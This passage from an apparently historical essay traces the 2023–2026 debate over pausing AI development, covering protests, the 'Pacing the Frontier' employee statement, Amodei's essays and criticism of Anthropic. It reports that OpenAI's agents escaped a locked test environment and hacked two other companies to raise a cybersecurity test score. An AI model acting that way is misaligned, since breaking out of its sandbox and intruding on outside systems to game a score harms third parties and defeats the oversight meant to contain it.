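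But the dispute also brought out opinions that had been hard to find. Christiano and Karnofsky said publicly that they would prefer that the world pause, and critics of the policies learned that some of their opponents were almost as worried as they were.

PauseAI still describes outside pressure as a complement to expert lobbying, much as Elmore did in 2023. It cites the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who spoke at its Brussels conference in February 2026. According to PauseAI, she agreed with the group but said she needed to see more public support. Elmore's theory predicts this response, but one sympathetic politician is weak evidence for the theory.

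### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

In March 2026, protesters in San Francisco marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked each company to pause if all the other labs agreed to, a more modest demand than an unconditional halt. The protesters accepted the companies' usual excuse, that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to a rival, and asked them to prove they meant it.

Four months later, some insiders asked for something similar. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development".

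A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The statement warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

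Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a count of the signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Dario Amodei signed it. This was a considerable change for Amodei, who had called a pause an extreme position in 2023, although the statement asked for the means to slow AI development and did not commit him to using them. Some signatories wanted more than the statement requested. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

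Nate Soares of MIRI responded much as he had to the companies' policies in 2023. He was glad the statement existed and called it progress, but thought it was "softpedaling". The employees had written that society might need "to buy time"; he would have written that it might need to stop before automated research got out of control. The statement's opening sentence described a better future as possible but "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commutes when they disagreed only about how likely it was to collapse.

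Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording on the merits but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. The same disagreement had arisen in October 2023, over whether to say exactly what one fears or something that more people will sign. The employees had at least changed the weaker position a great deal since then. Scaling policies asked each company to stop itself, while the statement's signatories openly said that competition kept companies from slowing down alone.

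### Slowing down without stopping

By September, leading figures at both companies had gone further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Soares had written in 2023 that nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly at all, while Pachocki still allowed for slower scaling, and for full speed a little longer.

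In the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He still defended Anthropic's attempt to find a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, but said he had become convinced over the previous few months that this was not enough. He argued that safety work needed time to catch up. Colbourn had made the same point in 2023, writing that safety research was far behind and needed years to catch up.

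Amodei disagreed with Colbourn's conclusion. In a second essay at the end of November, he wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because its benefits were great. He also believed AI could be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. This was a conditional pause, but it had no tests or thresholds and was far less specific than Anthropic's 2023 policy.

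The reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, shows how much disagreement remained. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction. But the group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone could not be enough. The group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

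Amodei and the AI Futures Project now agree that progress is too fast and that governments have to be involved. In 2023 this would have put them on the same side of most arguments about AI. They disagree about whether to stop first and negotiate afterwards, because Amodei thinks developers can probably learn to build the next systems safely while building them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Some people became more critical of the companies even as company leaders came closer to accepting the pause groups' diagnosis. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Greenblatt had wanted employees to plan for this kind of public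 resignation.

Hubinger, still at Anthropic, did not dismiss the concern. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he considered current models low risk but worried about future AI that repeatedly improved itself. He had told Colbourn almost the same thing three years earlier, when he was relaxed about the next generation of models but not the one after. At the growth rate Colbourn used, the hundredfold margin Hubinger gave then would have run out in late 2025. He had said "at least" a hundredfold, and no catastrophe followed, so he was right not to treat the margin as a deadline. But he had also wanted governments to be enforcing strict scaling policies by then, and no government was doing so.

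On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they concluded. Soares and Max Tegmark signed the statement.

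The effort's organiser, the Center for AI Safety, was not one of the groups that had fought scaling policies in 2023. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it was joining "a rare coalition", but its newsletter later credited it with leading the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week in *AISN #86*.

One charge was that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is fair, since the company had given up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy and explaining the change at length.

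It was also hard to tell from the statement what its supporters wanted. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they included Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos online), a leading figure in the "effective accelerationist" movement, which wants AI to advance faster. He and Soares could both object to Anthropic's power and its "self-serving" lobbying, but Soares wanted governments to shut down frontier development everywhere. The statement did not mention a pause. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into his company. The statement singled out Anthropic because Anthropic was the company that advertised itself as safe.
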